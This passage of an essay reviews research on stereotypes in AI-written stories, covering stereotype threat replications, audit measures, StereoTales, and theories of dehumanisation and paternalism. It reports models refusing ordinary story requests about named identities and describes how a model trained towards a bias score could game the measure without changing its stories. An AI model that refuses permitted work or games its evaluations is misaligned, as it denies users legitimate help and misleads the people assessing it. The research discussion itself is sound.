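| Native Americans | Historical topic in over 75% of 47 stories that mention them | Weaker sense of self and of belonging at school |
| Maria | Struggling student in about 93% of her stories | Less identification with schoolwork, weaker sense of belonging |
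| Priya | Star student in 76% of her 68 stories | Distress, and a risk of being singled out for not excelling |

Vassel and colleagues did not test any readers, and they call for studies of how AI tools affect students. The effects in the last column come from earlier psychological research, most of it on other kinds of material.

Of the stories about Maria, 30% concern science, technology, engineering or maths. This is close to the 33% that an even spread across school subjects would give, since the researchers classify five of the 15 subjects as belonging to these fields. They nevertheless interpret Maria's share as limited representation. The shares for Sarah (about half) and Priya (68%) are higher than an even spread would give.

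Priya's stories fit the stereotype that Asian students excel at science, but she appears in only about one of every 2,200 classroom stories. Students are unlikely to feel much pressure from a character they see so rarely, although other Asian characters could add to the effect.

### Stereotype threat and priming in larger studies

Part of the argument about readers relies on stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. It also relies on priming, in which brief exposure to a word or idea influences what people do next. In one experiment that Vassel and colleagues cite, some women saw words such as "dress" and "lipstick" too briefly to notice them. Afterwards they expressed a preference for the arts over maths, but women who had seen words such as "suit" did not.

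In another experiment they cite, from 1999, 46 Asian American women took a maths test. Those who had first answered questions about their ethnicity got 54% of the questions they attempted right. Those who had first answered questions about being women got 43% right, and a control group got 49%. Two teams published replications in 2014. Gibson, Losee and Vitiello, in *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, found the effect only after excluding participants who didn't know the stereotypes. Moon and Roeder, in *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, did not find it.

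A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, gives a better idea of the size of such effects. Researchers often express them as a standardised difference,

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the average scores of the two groups and $SD$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Flore and Wicherts (2015), in *Does Stereotype Threat Influence Performance of Girls in Stereotyped Domains?*, combined 47 results on maths, science and spatial tests and obtained −0.22. An average girl under stereotype threat would score at about the 41st percentile of girls who were not. However, they found signs that studies without an effect had often gone unpublished, which would make the true effect smaller.

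They called for a large replication. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) ran one with 2,064 students, fixing their methods and analysis in advance, and reported it in *The Influence of Gender Stereotype Threat on Mathematics Test Scores of Dutch High School Students*. Stereotype threat had no overall effect on the girls' scores, and neither the difficulty of the test nor the girls' anxiety about maths changed that.

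Priming with types of people also had almost no effect in a large test. A 1998 study had reported that people scored 13 percentage points higher on a trivia quiz after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018) repeated the study in 23 laboratories with 4,493 participants for a *Registered Replication Report* and found a difference of 0.14 percentage points.

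These results make it doubtful that reading one story about a struggling Maria would lower a Latina student's next test score. They are weaker evidence about the effects of reading such stories for years, because the experiments tested brief reminders. They also don't settle the claims about belonging and self-image. Vassel and colleagues base part of those claims on separate research, including a 2015 study of how representations they can identify with affect Native American students' sense of belonging at school.

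### Evidence from children's media

Research on textbooks and films is more relevant because it concerns material that children actually read and watch. Good, Woodzicka and Wingfield (2010), in *The Effects of Gender Stereotypic and Counter-Stereotypic Textbook Images on Science Performance*, gave high-school students the same chemistry lesson with different photographs. Girls understood the lesson better when the photographs showed female scientists than when they showed male ones, and boys showed the opposite pattern. The study had only 81 students, so it could easily have overestimated the effect. Because replications of similar experiments have failed, it needs repeating on a larger scale.

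Long-term studies of Disney princesses have had mixed results. *Pretty as a Princess* (Coyne et al., 2016) followed 198 young children and found that those who engaged more with princess films and toys behaved in more stereotypically feminine ways a year later. *Princess Power* (Coyne et al., 2021) followed children for about five years and found that those who had liked princesses more when they were small endorsed stereotypes about masculinity less as they approached adolescence.

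Neither princess study can establish cause and effect, because children choose their favourite films and parents who buy princess toys may differ from other parents in many ways. But the second result is a reason not to assume that children copy whatever asymmetry a researcher finds in a story. The verbs used for Cinderella score low in agency, for example, but a child may remember that she went to the ball after her stepmother had forbidden it.

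### Measuring readers directly

The story audits did not measure anyone's attitudes before and after reading, but studies of other AI output show that influence is possible. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and their opinions in a later survey shifted towards that side. Vassel and colleagues cite *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), in which people who had worked with a biased AI system continued to reproduce its bias when working without it.

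In both studies, people wrote or made decisions with a model's help, and the bias was directly relevant to their task. A bedtime story has no explicit opinion for a child to adopt. It might still affect the child, since readers may not resist a message they don't notice, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

A suitable experiment would randomly assign readers to stories that are identical except for who fills each role. For several weeks, one set of readers might read stories in which John tutors Maria, and another set the same stories with the roles swapped, with many different names used across the stories. The researchers would measure what readers believe about the social groups portrayed and, for readers who belong to those groups, their sense of belonging. A third set of readers, given unrelated stories, would show whether the stereotypical stories do harm or the reversed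 ones do good.

Small effects would make this expensive. With two groups of equal size, the number of readers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ at the usual 5% level is about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.22, the average in the meta-analysis of girls' test scores, would require about 320 readers per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would require about 6,300 per group. An experiment with 100 readers that found no effect would therefore provide almost no evidence against a small one.

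### Small tilts and rare prompts

Even a very small effect could matter if enough people read the stories. The number of extra stories that favour one group depends on how many stories a model writes, how often the relevant choice is open, and how uneven the choice is:

$$\text{extra stories} = N \times q \times \Delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of stories, $q$ is the share of requests that leave the choice to the model, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups' shares.

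Suppose a model writes a million stories, and one request in 10,000 asks for a star student who helps a struggling one. In the 2023 audit, Maria's share of the struggling students exceeded her share of the stars by 17.6 percentage points. If this model behaves the same way, Maria would be the struggling student in about 18 more of these 100 stories than she would be the star. Suppose also that half of all requests leave the hero's gender open, and the model chooses a boy 51% of the time and a girl 49%. That 2-point difference would produce 10,000 more stories about boys than about girls.

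The weaker tilt appears in far more stories, but a single product could reverse that. If a company built the tutoring prompt into a worksheet generator and schools used it 100,000 times, the worksheets would contain about 17,600 more struggling students named Maria than star students named Maria. The company would write the prompt once, and the pupils who read the stories would have no say in it. An audit of short prompts would be directly relevant to such a product, even if few people type those prompts themselves.

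The totals also don't show who reads the stories. A class might read 30 of the worksheets in a year, while readers of the other stories might each see one or two. In WildChat, a few people generated most of the fiction, so a model's defaults would reach them far more often than anyone else. Adding up stories also assumes that many mild ones affect readers as much as a few extreme ones, which no one has tested. A pupil might forget a hundred stories with male heroes but remember for years one in which a girl with her name was the slowest in the class.

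## Whether story measures avoid the floor effect

Counting hostile words would give most polite chatbots a score near zero. Roles, verbs and characters' backgrounds provide more to count, but a higher score isn't always more accurate.

### Measuring dehumanisation with words

In *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky measured four components of dehumanisation in 30 years of *New York Times* articles.

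| Component | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | Pleasantness of the words around a group's name, and the attitude that verbs imply towards the group |
| Denial of agency | Share of the group's verbs that imply high agency |
| Moral disgust | Similarity between the group's name and words such as "sin" and "pervert" |
| Vermin metaphor | Similarity between the group's name and words such as "rats" and "fleas" |

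The similarities come from word embeddings, lists of numbers that software learns from the contexts each word appears in. Two words can be similar without appearing in the same sentence. The researchers used embeddings for disgust because the relevant words were too rare to count, even in the news. The method can detect a difference between two words for the same people. By 2015, the words most similar to "homosexual" included "pedophilia" and "abhorrent", while those most similar to "gay" included "couples" and "equality".

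Learning a reliable embedding for a group, however, requires a lot of text about that group. The newspaper collection had 93,977 paragraphs that mentioned LGBTQ people, but a keyword search of the 500,000 stories that Shieh and colleagues collected found nine characters described as "gay", which is far too few.

The agency measure avoids the floor effect. It uses the verb lexicon by Sap and colleagues, so it works for any character who does something, as long as researchers know the character's group.

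### Replacing a person with another word

Another approach removes the word for a person and calculates which words could fill the gap. Card, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, did this with mentions of immigrants. In "the tendency of ___ to flock together", a language model would consider an animal word quite likely. The researchers added up the probabilities of all the words in six categories: animals, cargo, disease, floods or tides, machines, and vermin. They then compared the average probabilities for two sets of sentences:

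$$D = \log\left(\frac{\bar{P}_A}{\bar{P}_B}\right)$$

Over the past two decades, Republican speeches scored higher than Democratic ones, and mentions of Mexican immigrants scored slightly higher than mentions of European immigrants. Three of the researchers also judged whether an animal word would fit in a sample of the gaps, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the model's log probabilities.

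Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, adapted the method to find texts that describe technology as if it were human, which they call the inverse of dehumanisation. They compare the probability of "he", "she" and similar pronouns with that of "it" and other non-human pronouns:

$$A = \log\left(\frac{P_{human}}{P_{non\text{-}human}}\right)$$

A score of 0 means that a human pronoun and a non-human one are equally likely. In a random sample of sentences from the data, the average was −3.28, which corresponds to a non-human pronoun being about 27 times as likely as a human one.

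The score would probably be high for nearly all story characters. In "___ was afraid to tell her mother", "she" is far more likely than "it", whether the character is Elena or Maria. This would be a ceiling effect, which hides differences just as a floor effect does.

None of these three studies tested stories by chatbots, so we can only infer that scores for vermin metaphors or disgust would be near zero. The inference is plausible because Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) note in *StereoTales* that modern models trained to behave acceptably rarely produce overtly harmful text. A ratio between groups could still be large when both probabilities are tiny, but the result might then depend on harmless sentences such as "The ___ were herded onto the bus", which suggests animals even in a story about a school trip.

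### What a count of zero can show

Suppose a word list finds no dehumanising phrases in 10,000 stories. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent stories is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

The count is good evidence that such phrases are rare, but a model with a rate just below this limit could still produce almost 300 stories containing them in a million.

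The count is much less useful for comparing groups. If 0.02% of stories about one group and 0.001% of stories about another contained a dehumanising phrase, the first rate would be 20 times the second. But in a sample of 10,000 stories about each group, only about two stories about the first group, and probably none about the second, would contain such a phrase.

The limit also rises if the list misses phrases or the stories are similar. If the list finds only half of all dehumanising phrases, the limit doubles to 0.06%. If the 10,000 stories are really 100 stories that a model repeated with small changes, the limit rises to about 3%.

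### Less hostility, but other differences

Tuning reduces open hostility but doesn't necessarily remove favouritism. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and used a classifier to label the results positive, neutral or negative. Most of the models that could respond to these openings favoured "we". Across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher for "They are".

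Models trained to follow instructions showed less hostility towards "them" than their base models, but no significant reduction in favouritism towards "us". Models trained further on people's preferences tended to show less of both, although significant favouritism remained. The second comparison is less reliable because the preference-tuned models received a different prompt, which included a sentence from a website as context.

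Hostility can also return with further training. After the researchers trained small base models on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats, the odds of a negative sentence were 550% higher for "They are", up from 83% higher before. Developers could therefore still use a count that is zero for today's assistants to detect a badly tuned version.

The sentences don't show how models treat any particular group, since "they" could be anyone. Research on dialect addresses race more directly. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found covert prejudice against speakers of African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which reviews that work, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans positively when the prompt mentioned race but negatively when only the dialect suggested it. This gap was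 especially large in models trained with human feedback.

Later studies found the same prejudice in newer tests. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found dialect bias in judgements about housing and also studied two Nigerian varieties of English.

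These studies show that bias can remain after open hostility has disappeared, but they don't show that stories reveal it. Abdullah and Orji argue that audits can miss dialect bias if they inspect only generated text, as most story audits do. It's also unclear how much the bias matters in practice. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) measured which stereotypes models associate with a dialect and left the effects on real decisions to future research.

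Story research had already found group differences in polite text. *Marked Personas* found that words such as "identity" and "fit" were distinctive of non-binary characters. These words are not hostile, so a search for insults would have missed them. Le Jeune and colleagues credit such work on free-form text but consider it too focused on English and on US categories of gender and race.

### StereoTales

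Le Jeune and colleagues argue that frontier models have largely saturated older tests, with scores so close to perfect that the tests can no longer show much. Their main example is BBQ, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7%. In BBQ, a model answers questions about people from different groups, often with too little information to know the answer.

They therefore tested 23 recent models with open-ended stories. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a low income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model chose everything else. Combining 79 attribute values with 36 situations gave 2,844 prompts, which native speakers translated to cover ten languages. Each model wrote one story of about 200 words for each prompt in each language, which produced over 650,000 stories.

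Three language models then recorded the main character's profile, covering 19 attributes such as age, religion, education and job. The researchers looked for attributes that appeared together unusually often, using a ratio called lift:

$$\text{Lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If 10% of all characters work in the arts but 29% of non-binary characters do, the lift is 2.9. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2.

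In the UK, 247 people rated whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Across all languages, 118 of 784 associations met this standard. The number per model ranged from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and larger or more capable models did not have fewer.

The table gives some of the associations that counted as harmful, from an online summary by Le Jeune and colleagues.

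| Attribute in the prompt | Over-represented attribute | Models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Job in the arts | 23 | 2.9 |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | 2.6 |
| Unemployed | Homeless | 15 | 3.7 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 | 3.5 |
| Woman | Administrative or support job | 3 | 2.5 |
| Child | Asexual | 1 | 116.7 |

Many associations depended on the language of the prompt. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated, while an association between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the researchers link to developing countries. A model that did well on an English audit could therefore do worse in Hindi.

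Instructions helped only when they were specific. Forbidding stereotypical depictions led to fewer harmful associations, but encouraging diverse and inclusive characters did not.

The 23 models also rated the associations, and their average ratings correlated moderately with people's (Spearman's correlation 0.62). But they underestimated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, education and income, and slightly overestimated it for gender. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research. Developers who rely on a model to check its own stories could miss some of the most common problems.

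An association could count as harmful even if the raters disagreed. The one between rural characters and retirement did so with an average rating of 2.9, below the middle of the scale. Eight raters could produce that average if three gave it a 1 and five gave it a 4. The raters were mostly White and all lived in the UK, so they may have missed stereotypes that matter elsewhere.

StereoTales supports the claim that stories reveal differences after older tests stop doing so, but it doesn't directly compare its measure with a count of hostile words. BBQ scores answers to questions, and Le Jeune and colleagues did not report a count of hostile words in their stories, though the stories are public and anyone could run one. StereoTales also measures who characters are rather than what they do. For example, an unemployed character might be homeless and still solve every problem in the story.

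### Whether short tests predict long texts

A saturated short test would still be reassuring if its results carried over to stories. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bias in Language Models* with seven models from two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM. The short tests measured, for example, whether a model assigns a higher probability to "he" or "she" after the name of an occupation. For the long texts, the models wrote profiles of imaginary product users, exercises for people learning English, and bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job.

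The researchers calculated three scores. Two of them use $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$, the shares of men and women for occupation $o$, and average over all $O$ occupations:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p_o^m - p_o^f), \qquad \text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o |p_o^m - p_o^f|$$

Skew shows whether men or women are more common overall, and neutrality shows how far each occupation is from an even split. If every surgeon is a man and every nurse is a woman, the skew is 0 but the neutrality score is 1, its worst value. The third score measures how often the gender matches the stereotype for the job.

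Among the three Llama 2 models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on all three short tests, but in only two of nine comparisons on the long texts. A model picked at random from the three would be the least biased in three of nine comparisons on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

Three or four models per family are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and all seven models are now old. But nothing in the study supports treating a near-perfect score on a short test as evidence about stories.

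Results for one kind of long text did not predict results for another well either. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories could still write unbalanced language exercises, so an audit of one kind can't replace an audit of another. Lum and colleagues recommend testing models on the specific task people will use them for.

### Why roles and verbs give more to compare

Nearly every story has a character who does something, and many have one who helps another. Researchers who measure who acts and who helps therefore get a result from almost every story, while a search for hostile words may find none in thousands of stories.

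Suppose researchers have 5,000 stories about each of two groups, and the main character solves the problem in about half of them. If the stories are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5{,}000} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.02$$

The researchers could therefore detect a difference of a few percentage points. If they found none, any real difference would probably be at most about two points.

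Stories can also show differences between models that seem equally polite. In StereoTales, about 60% of the main characters written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were women, while about 60% of those written by OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini were men.

### Where floors return

Story measures fail when the stories don't contain what they compare. A subordination ratio can't be calculated without characters from the group, and models almost never used distinctively Pacific Islander names. Measures based on rare words have the same problem, as with the career words that some models never used in bedtime stories.

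Characters without a gender are a less obvious case. Lum and colleagues excluded texts that contained no gendered pronouns. If a model wrote 100 stories about engineers and left 90 of the engineers without a gender, the score would depend on the other ten. Nine men and one woman would give a difference of 80 percentage points. If the model left all 100 without a gender, there would be no score.

Refusals can remove whole stories. Devinney and colleagues gave a chat version of Llama 2 prompts that placed named identities, such as "a Muslim woman" or "a trans Christian", in everyday situations such as going shopping. Of the 6,275 responses, 3,239 (52%) counted as answers. The rest were full or possible refusals, many of which called the request inappropriate or unsafe. The refusal detector was about 95% accurate and was more likely to miss a refusal than to mistake an answer for one.

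Devinney and colleagues consider systematic refusal a harm in itself, because it treats some identities, and the subject of identity, as risky. Refusal can also distort other measures. Suppose that without refusals, a model would write 100 stories about each of two groups, and the main character would need rescue in 20 of the stories about each group. If the model refuses to write 15 of those 20 stories for one group and refuses none for the other, the measured rates are 5 out of 85 (6%) and 20 out of 100 (20%). The group whose stories the model refuses would then seem to have more agency.

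Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models seem to refuse ordinary story requests less often. *Once Upon a Bias* lost only about 6% of its planned stories to refusals and failed outputs, although its prompts did not mention trans people or religions. Researchers should still report refusals separately for each group.

Without refusing, a model can also write a story that gives no clue to any character's race, gender or age. A comparison between groups would then cover only the stories that do give such clues, and those may not be typical.

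### Detecting the wrong thing

A measure can avoid the floor because it picks up something other than what it is meant to measure. In the study of text annotation, 18 of 19 models rated texts in African American English as more toxic. If researchers used these models to look for hostility, stories with Black characters who speak that dialect could get higher scores even if nobody in them was hostile. The scores would no longer be near zero, but they would partly reflect the models' bias.

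A measure is sensitive if it can register differences, and valid if it measures what researchers say it does. In *Once Upon a Bias*, counts of agency words differed consistently between daughters and sons but correlated only weakly with readers' judgements of agency, so the measure seems to be sensitive but not very valid.

StereoTales has a milder version of the problem. Of its 784 associations, 666 did not count as harmful, including the one between old age and retirement. A model that never linked the two would have fewer associations, but its older characters would be less realistic. The total number of associations is therefore a poor measure of bias, and the number of harmful ones depends on the raters' judgments.

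Researchers can check a measure's validity by introducing a known difference into stories. For example, they could take 200 finished stories in which John rescues Maria and swap the names and pronouns. A valid measure of who rescues whom should then give the opposite result. They could also change individual words, such as "walked" to "marched", without changing the plot. If the rescue score changes, the measure is responding to style.

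### False positives from many comparisons

Measures that always have something to compare also produce more chance findings. The 79 attribute values in StereoTales can form more than 5,000 pairs for each model, counting both directions. If there were no real associations, testing these pairs at the usual 5% level without correction could still produce about 250 findings by chance. StereoTales reports roughly that many per model, so its corrections are essential.

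For its individual pairs, the study used the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{0.05}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tests. The results up to that position count as significant. With 30 tests, the sum in the denominator is about 4, so the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.0004 to be significant on its own. The procedure keeps the expected share of false findings at or below 5%, even if the tests are related.

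The study doesn't rule out false findings altogether. Because it lists any association found in at least one of the 23 models, false findings can build up across models. Six of the 118 harmful associations appeared in every model, which chance can't plausibly explain. But 32 appeared in only one model, and these need confirmation with new stories.

A large lift doesn't make an association more trustworthy. The lift of 116.7 between children and asexuality means that fewer than 1% of the characters in the comparison were asexual, because the share among children can't exceed 100%. Since stories about children seldom mention sexual orientation, the result may rest on a few characters. The software might have labelled some of them asexual just because they had no romantic interests.

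### Training a model to pass the measure

Developers already use bias tests to track progress. Lum and colleagues note that Anthropic reported an improvement on BBQ between its first two Claude models. But if a developer trains a model towards a score, the score can improve more than the stories do.

Suppose a company trains a model to use as many agency words in bedtime stories for daughters as in those for sons. The model could learn to write "Brave, determined Mira waited on the roof until her brother came with the raft." This adds agency words, but her brother still rescues her. A plot measure would be harder to satisfy this way, although a model could learn to let Mira solve a small problem at the end of every story.

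Training on specific prompts can have the same effect. A model might learn to balance the names when asked for a story about a star student and a struggling one, but still favour John when a teacher asks for a worksheet about a study group. An audit that used the original prompts would then find no difference, even though the worksheets had one.

Researchers can make this less likely by keeping some prompts secret and changing them regularly. They can also test a model with measures that its developer did not use in training. If the agency words become equal but readers still find that the brothers make most decisions, the training has changed the vocabulary more than the stories.

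## Whether these asymmetries amount to dehumanisation

Suppose a model writes 100 stories in which Maria struggles with chemistry, thanks her tutor and passes. The stories repeatedly put her in the lower role, but whether they also dehumanise her depends on the definition of dehumanisation. Psychologists have proposed several definitions, and critics doubt that the concept explains as much as its proponents claim.

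### Two ways to seem less than human

Haslam (2006), in *Dehumanization*, argued that researchers had rarely defined the "humanness" that people deny to others, and distinguished two senses of the term. Uniquely human characteristics set people apart from other animals and include self-control, refinement, moral judgement and complex thought. Human nature characteristics are typical of people even if other animals share them, and include emotion, warmth, curiosity and agency. In the same way, wings are a core feature of birds even though bats also have them.

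In three studies, participants rated personality traits on both senses of humanness. "Analytical" and "absentminded" were among the uniquely human traits, while "curious", "determined" and "emotional" belonged to human nature. The two sets of ratings were unrelated or negatively related, which suggests they measure different things.

Haslam describes one form of dehumanisation for each sense of humanness. In the animalistic form, which he associates with disgust and contempt, people seem to lack uniquely human traits and appear coarse, childlike or driven by appetite. In the mechanistic form, which he associates with indifference, people seem to lack human nature and appear cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable, like machines.

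Neither form of dehumanisation requires hatred. In a test of automatic associations, people linked artists more with animals and businesspeople more with robots, although neither group is a usual target of prejudice. Stories could therefore dehumanise a group in this broad sense without using hostile language.

### Emotions, minds and direct ratings

Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues developed a narrower theory about emotions, called infrahumanisation. People share basic emotions such as fear with other animals but tend to regard complex ones, such as guilt, pride and nostalgia, as uniquely human. According to Haslam's review, people attribute complex emotions more to their own group than to other groups, but show no such difference for basic emotions.

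Researchers could look for the same pattern in stories. If $c$ is the average number of complex emotions per character and $b$ the average number of basic ones, they could compare groups A and B with

$$I = (c_A - c_B) - (b_A - b_B)$$

Suppose Group A's characters have an average of three complex and three basic emotions. If Group B's characters have one complex and three basic emotions, $I$ is 2, which fits the theory. If they have one of each, $I$ is 0, because Group B's characters have fewer emotions overall but the gap is the same for complex and basic emotions. Because a language model has no group of its own, researchers would have to justify their choice of Group A, for example by using the group that appears most often by default.

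The study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues shows why complex emotions need to be counted separately as well as in total. The models named pride less often when answering as a woman than when answering as a man, but they named disappointment, another complex emotion, more often. Infrahumanisation would predict that both are named less often for women, so a stereotype about pride is a better explanation.

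Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found that people attribute mental capacities to different beings along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel, for example hunger or pleasure, and agency is the capacity to plan, act and control oneself. A baby seems high in experience but low in agency. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, consider these dimensions close to Haslam's two senses of humanness.

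Agency as a mental capacity is different from agency in a plot. A prisoner in a locked cell can plan an escape and control her temper, so she has mental agency even if a guard makes every decision that affects the plot.

Harris and Fiske (2006) linked dehumanisation to groups that people see as neither warm nor competent, such as drug addicts and homeless people. Over (2021) explains in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* that participants viewing pictures of these groups had less activity in a brain region involved in thinking about other minds. In later work, people also used fewer words about mental states when describing such a person's day. Researchers could easily apply that measure to stories.

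Kteily and colleagues (2015) asked people directly how "evolved" they considered different groups. Their scale shows a row of figures, from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human, and participants choose the point that best represents a group. Americans who rated Arabs as less "evolved" were also more likely to support discrimination against them.

### What would count as a match

The table shows what a story must contain for each asymmetry to match a theory. It leaves out the scale by Kteily and colleagues because that scale records people's opinions of a group and doesn't specify which qualities a dehumanising portrayal lacks.

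| Theory | Omission | Subordination | Reduced agency | Reduced interiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-like form (Haslam) | No match | Character seems coarse or childlike | Character seems unable to reason or control herself | Complex thoughts are missing |
| Machine-like form (Haslam) | No match | Character is passive and replaceable | Character also seems cold or empty | Feelings and depth are missing |
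| Infrahumanisation (Leyens) | No match | No match | No match | Complex emotions are missing, basic ones are present |
| Dimensions of mind (Gray) | No match | No match | Character seems unable to plan | Character seems unable to feel |
| Neither warm nor competent (Harris and Fiske) | No match | Character also seems hostile | Character also seems hostile | Character seems to have no mind |

Omission doesn't match any of the theories, because they all concern how people see someone, and a story can't portray an absent character as lacking human qualities. A related idea that comes closer is Susan Opotow's work on moral exclusion, described by Haslam, in which people are placed outside the community to whom fairness applies. One of its milder forms is perceiving others as "nonexistent". But a model could leave a group out for many other reasons, including a narrow choice of names, so absence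 alone is weak evidence of moral exclusion.

Subordination isn't dehumanisation by itself either. The struggling student in the classroom stories is portrayed as able to think, since explaining chemical reactions to someone incapable of complex thought would be pointless. Dehumanisation is more plausible in some other subordinate roles, such as that of a patient. Haslam notes that critics of modern medicine accuse it of treating patients as passive bodies and ignoring their feelings. A story in which a surgeon repairs a silent patient would fit the machine-like form of dehumanisation, but one in which the patient questions the treatment and worries about her children would not. Nguyen and colleagues found that most characters from a group of countries including Haiti and Nepal were patients, so researchers could usefully check which kind of patient those stories describe.

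Of these asymmetries, giving a group's characters less inner life comes closest to dehumanisation, provided that complex emotions or signs of individuality are missing. The evidence on gender doesn't fit this well, because most of the models that Xu and Wang tested gave women more emotion words than men. But a count of all emotion words doesn't show whether complex emotions are present, since a character could be afraid in every scene and never feel guilt or nostalgia.

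### A mild form of dehumanisation, or paternalism

The argument for calling these asymmetries mild dehumanisation relies mostly on the machine-like form of dehumanisation. Hundreds of struggling Marias who all need the same help are interchangeable, and many may also be passive. Haslam summarises the work of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who includes interchangeability and the denial of autonomy among seven components of objectification, or treating people as things.

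Friendly language could hide dehumanisation. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) warns that dehumanising narratives can be positive on the surface. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) gives the example of "inspiring", which seems harmless until a comparison shows that it replaces words such as "reliable" for some groups.

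But models write interchangeable characters from every social group. Many characters in the neutral workplace stories were named Sarah or John, and few people would conclude from this that the models dehumanise White people. Interchangeability is evidence of dehumanisation only if it affects some groups more than others. Lee and colleagues found such a difference between texts about African Americans and White Americans, but it was modest.

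The machine-like form of dehumanisation also combines passivity with coldness, whereas the characters in these stories are often warm. *Once Upon a Bias* found that bedtime stories for daughters had fewer agency words than those for sons but more communion words. Haslam's idea of human nature includes both agency and warmth, so adding the two rates gives a rough check: 81.5 words per 1,000 for daughters and 80.9 for sons. The word lists weren't designed to measure humanness, and some words may be counted twice, but these totals give no sign that the stories for daughters contain less human nature overall.

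Paternalism explains this combination better. It means treating people as warm but incapable, so it predicts both more affection and less control. Harris and Fiske's theory would not count such characters as dehumanised, because it applies only to groups that seem to lack both warmth and competence. Opotow also lists condescension as a milder process than dehumanisation, and includes in it treating others as "irrational and childlike".

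A defender of the dehumanisation view could reply that warmth doesn't make up for a loss of autonomy. The daughter who renovates her father's home for his safety may love him and still ignore his judgement. Haslam's animal-like form of dehumanisation includes seeing people as childlike, and he notes that racist images have sometimes portrayed other ethnic groups as innocent children. Dehumanisation and paternalism can therefore overlap.

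The overlap is greatest in stories about adults with intellectual disabilities. In the study by Coffey and colleagues, these characters seemed younger and had less say in decisions than other characters. Treating an adult as a child denies some of the qualities that Haslam considers uniquely human, such as maturity and self-control. But *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026) points out that people can attribute fewer of these traits to someone for other reasons. For example, they attribute fewer to children because children are less mature. A story in which an adult needs support with a difficult decision may likewise describe a disability without presenting the person as less human.

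Haslam also summarises Robert Bogdan and Steven Taylor's account of how to see disabled people as fully human. It involves attributing thoughts to them, recognising them as distinct individuals, seeing that they give as well as receive, and giving them a place in a community. Researchers could turn these points into questions for coding stories. Suppose a bus driver helps Daniel, who has an intellectual disability, get off at the right stop. If the story ends there, Daniel only receives help. If Daniel also argues with the driver about football and reminds him which passenger needs the ramp, the story covers all four points, even though Daniel still needs help.

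On current evidence, stereotyping and paternalism describe the findings on gender and age better than dehumanisation does. The findings on disability are harder to classify, because portraying disabled adults as childlike can be stereotyping, paternalistic and dehumanising at the same time.

### Whether cruelty needs a denial of humanity

Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that dehumanisation explains even extreme violence. One of them, Over, questions whether people see the victims of such violence as similar to animals or objects, and whether seeing them this way makes them easier to harm. Nazi propaganda compared Jewish people to parasites but also called them traitors and criminals, which only humans can be. Perpetrators also humiliate victims in public to warn others, which would be pointless if they saw the group as rats. Seeing someone as lacking civility, refinement and mature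 judgement also need not make them easier to harm, since parents see babies this way and care for them devotedly.

Over builds on arguments by the philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom. In a passage from *Down Girl* (2018) quoted by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, Manne argues that shared human capacities make a person relatable but also "potentially dangerous and threatening". For example, only someone capable of judgement can shame another person. A misogynist may therefore be hostile to a woman because he recognises her as fully human.

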